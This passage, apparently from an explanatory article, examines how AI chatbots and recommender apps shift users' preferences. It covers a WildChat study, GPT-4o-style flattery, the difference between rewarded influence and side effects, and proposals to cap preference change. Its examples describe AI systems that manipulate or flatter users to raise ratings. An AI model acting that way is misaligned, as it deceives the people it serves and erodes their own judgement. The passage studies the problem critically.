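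They looked for traces of the effect in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures moved downwards after updates, but only two of these changes were statistically significant, and the change in the main measure was not.

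Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. People's messages to a chatbot are a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone may stop asking about religion because her question has been answered. The researchers suggest a better test, which would use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

### Rewarded influence, side effects and learning

Discussions of these studies can easily confuse influence that training rewarded with influence that nobody rewarded, or with ordinary learning. The video app is an example of rewarded influence, because changing the viewer raises the app's later score and training favours whatever raises that score. The best demonstrations of rewarded influence so far come from simulations. Flattery like GPT-4o's is different, because it can earn a thumbs-up in the first conversation, before it has changed anybody. If it also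 makes users less willing to apologise to their friends, that change is a side effect unless it later leads to higher ratings.

The network that made people see sad faces influenced them only as a side effect. Its training rewarded it for matching earlier answers, not for changing the answers of later participants. There was therefore no incentive to remove, but accurate training labels would have helped. To test whether an assistant influences users because its training rewards that influence, a researcher could train two copies, one on ratings from users who keep talking to it and one on ratings from strangers who see a single answer. If the first copy changed its users more, the chance to earn higher ratings by changing them would be a likely reason.

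The people who estimated dots more accurately after working with an accurate program had learned something, and would presumably be pleased. Krueger and colleagues say it is often better to remove a system's incentive to change preferences than to give it an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence ought to change people.

Learning and manipulation can produce the same scores. Suppose the figures in the video example describe a man who spends his evenings on the sofa and rates each week 0.6. An app then persuades him to take up running. He is miserable in the first week and rates it 0.2, but he rates every later week 0.9. His old self would have rated a week of running 0.1. Every total is the same as in the video example, but most people would think the app had helped him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems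 desirable.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change isn't enough, because Alice approves of her new diet. Requiring their approval beforehand would rule out the running. Sharma and colleagues suggest looking at whether a person's beliefs are accurate, whether their value judgements are their own and whether their actions fit their values. By these criteria, Bob has been wronged because the theories are false, however much he enjoys them. The runner has no false beliefs, and he can stop running if he likes. The woman who now watches gossip is the hardest case. It would help to tell her how the app changed her taste and what it gained by doing so, then ask whether she wants her documentaries back.

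### Limits on influence and what they cost

Developers could avoid some of these judgements by training a system on the preferences people had before they used it. However, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values drift between generations and change suddenly when circumstances do, so a system tied to old preferences serves people worse each year. Measuring the preferences again doesn't fully solve this, because the system may have influenced them by then.

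*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much preferences change instead. Developers would compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as having no assistant. They would cap both the total difference over a period and the shift in any one step. Both caps are needed. If a complete change of taste counts as 1, a limit of 0.05 a week alone would still allow a complete change in 20 weeks.

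A cap treats good and bad influence alike, so a tutor who gives a bored pupil a love of mathematics might exceed it as easily as the app that sells gossip. The baseline is also hard to choose, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that it depends on a person's culture and stage of life. Nobody can observe what one woman would have wanted if she had never opened the app. A company could estimate the app's average effect by withholding it from randomly chosen people, but they would have to do without it for months and would still talk to friends who used it.
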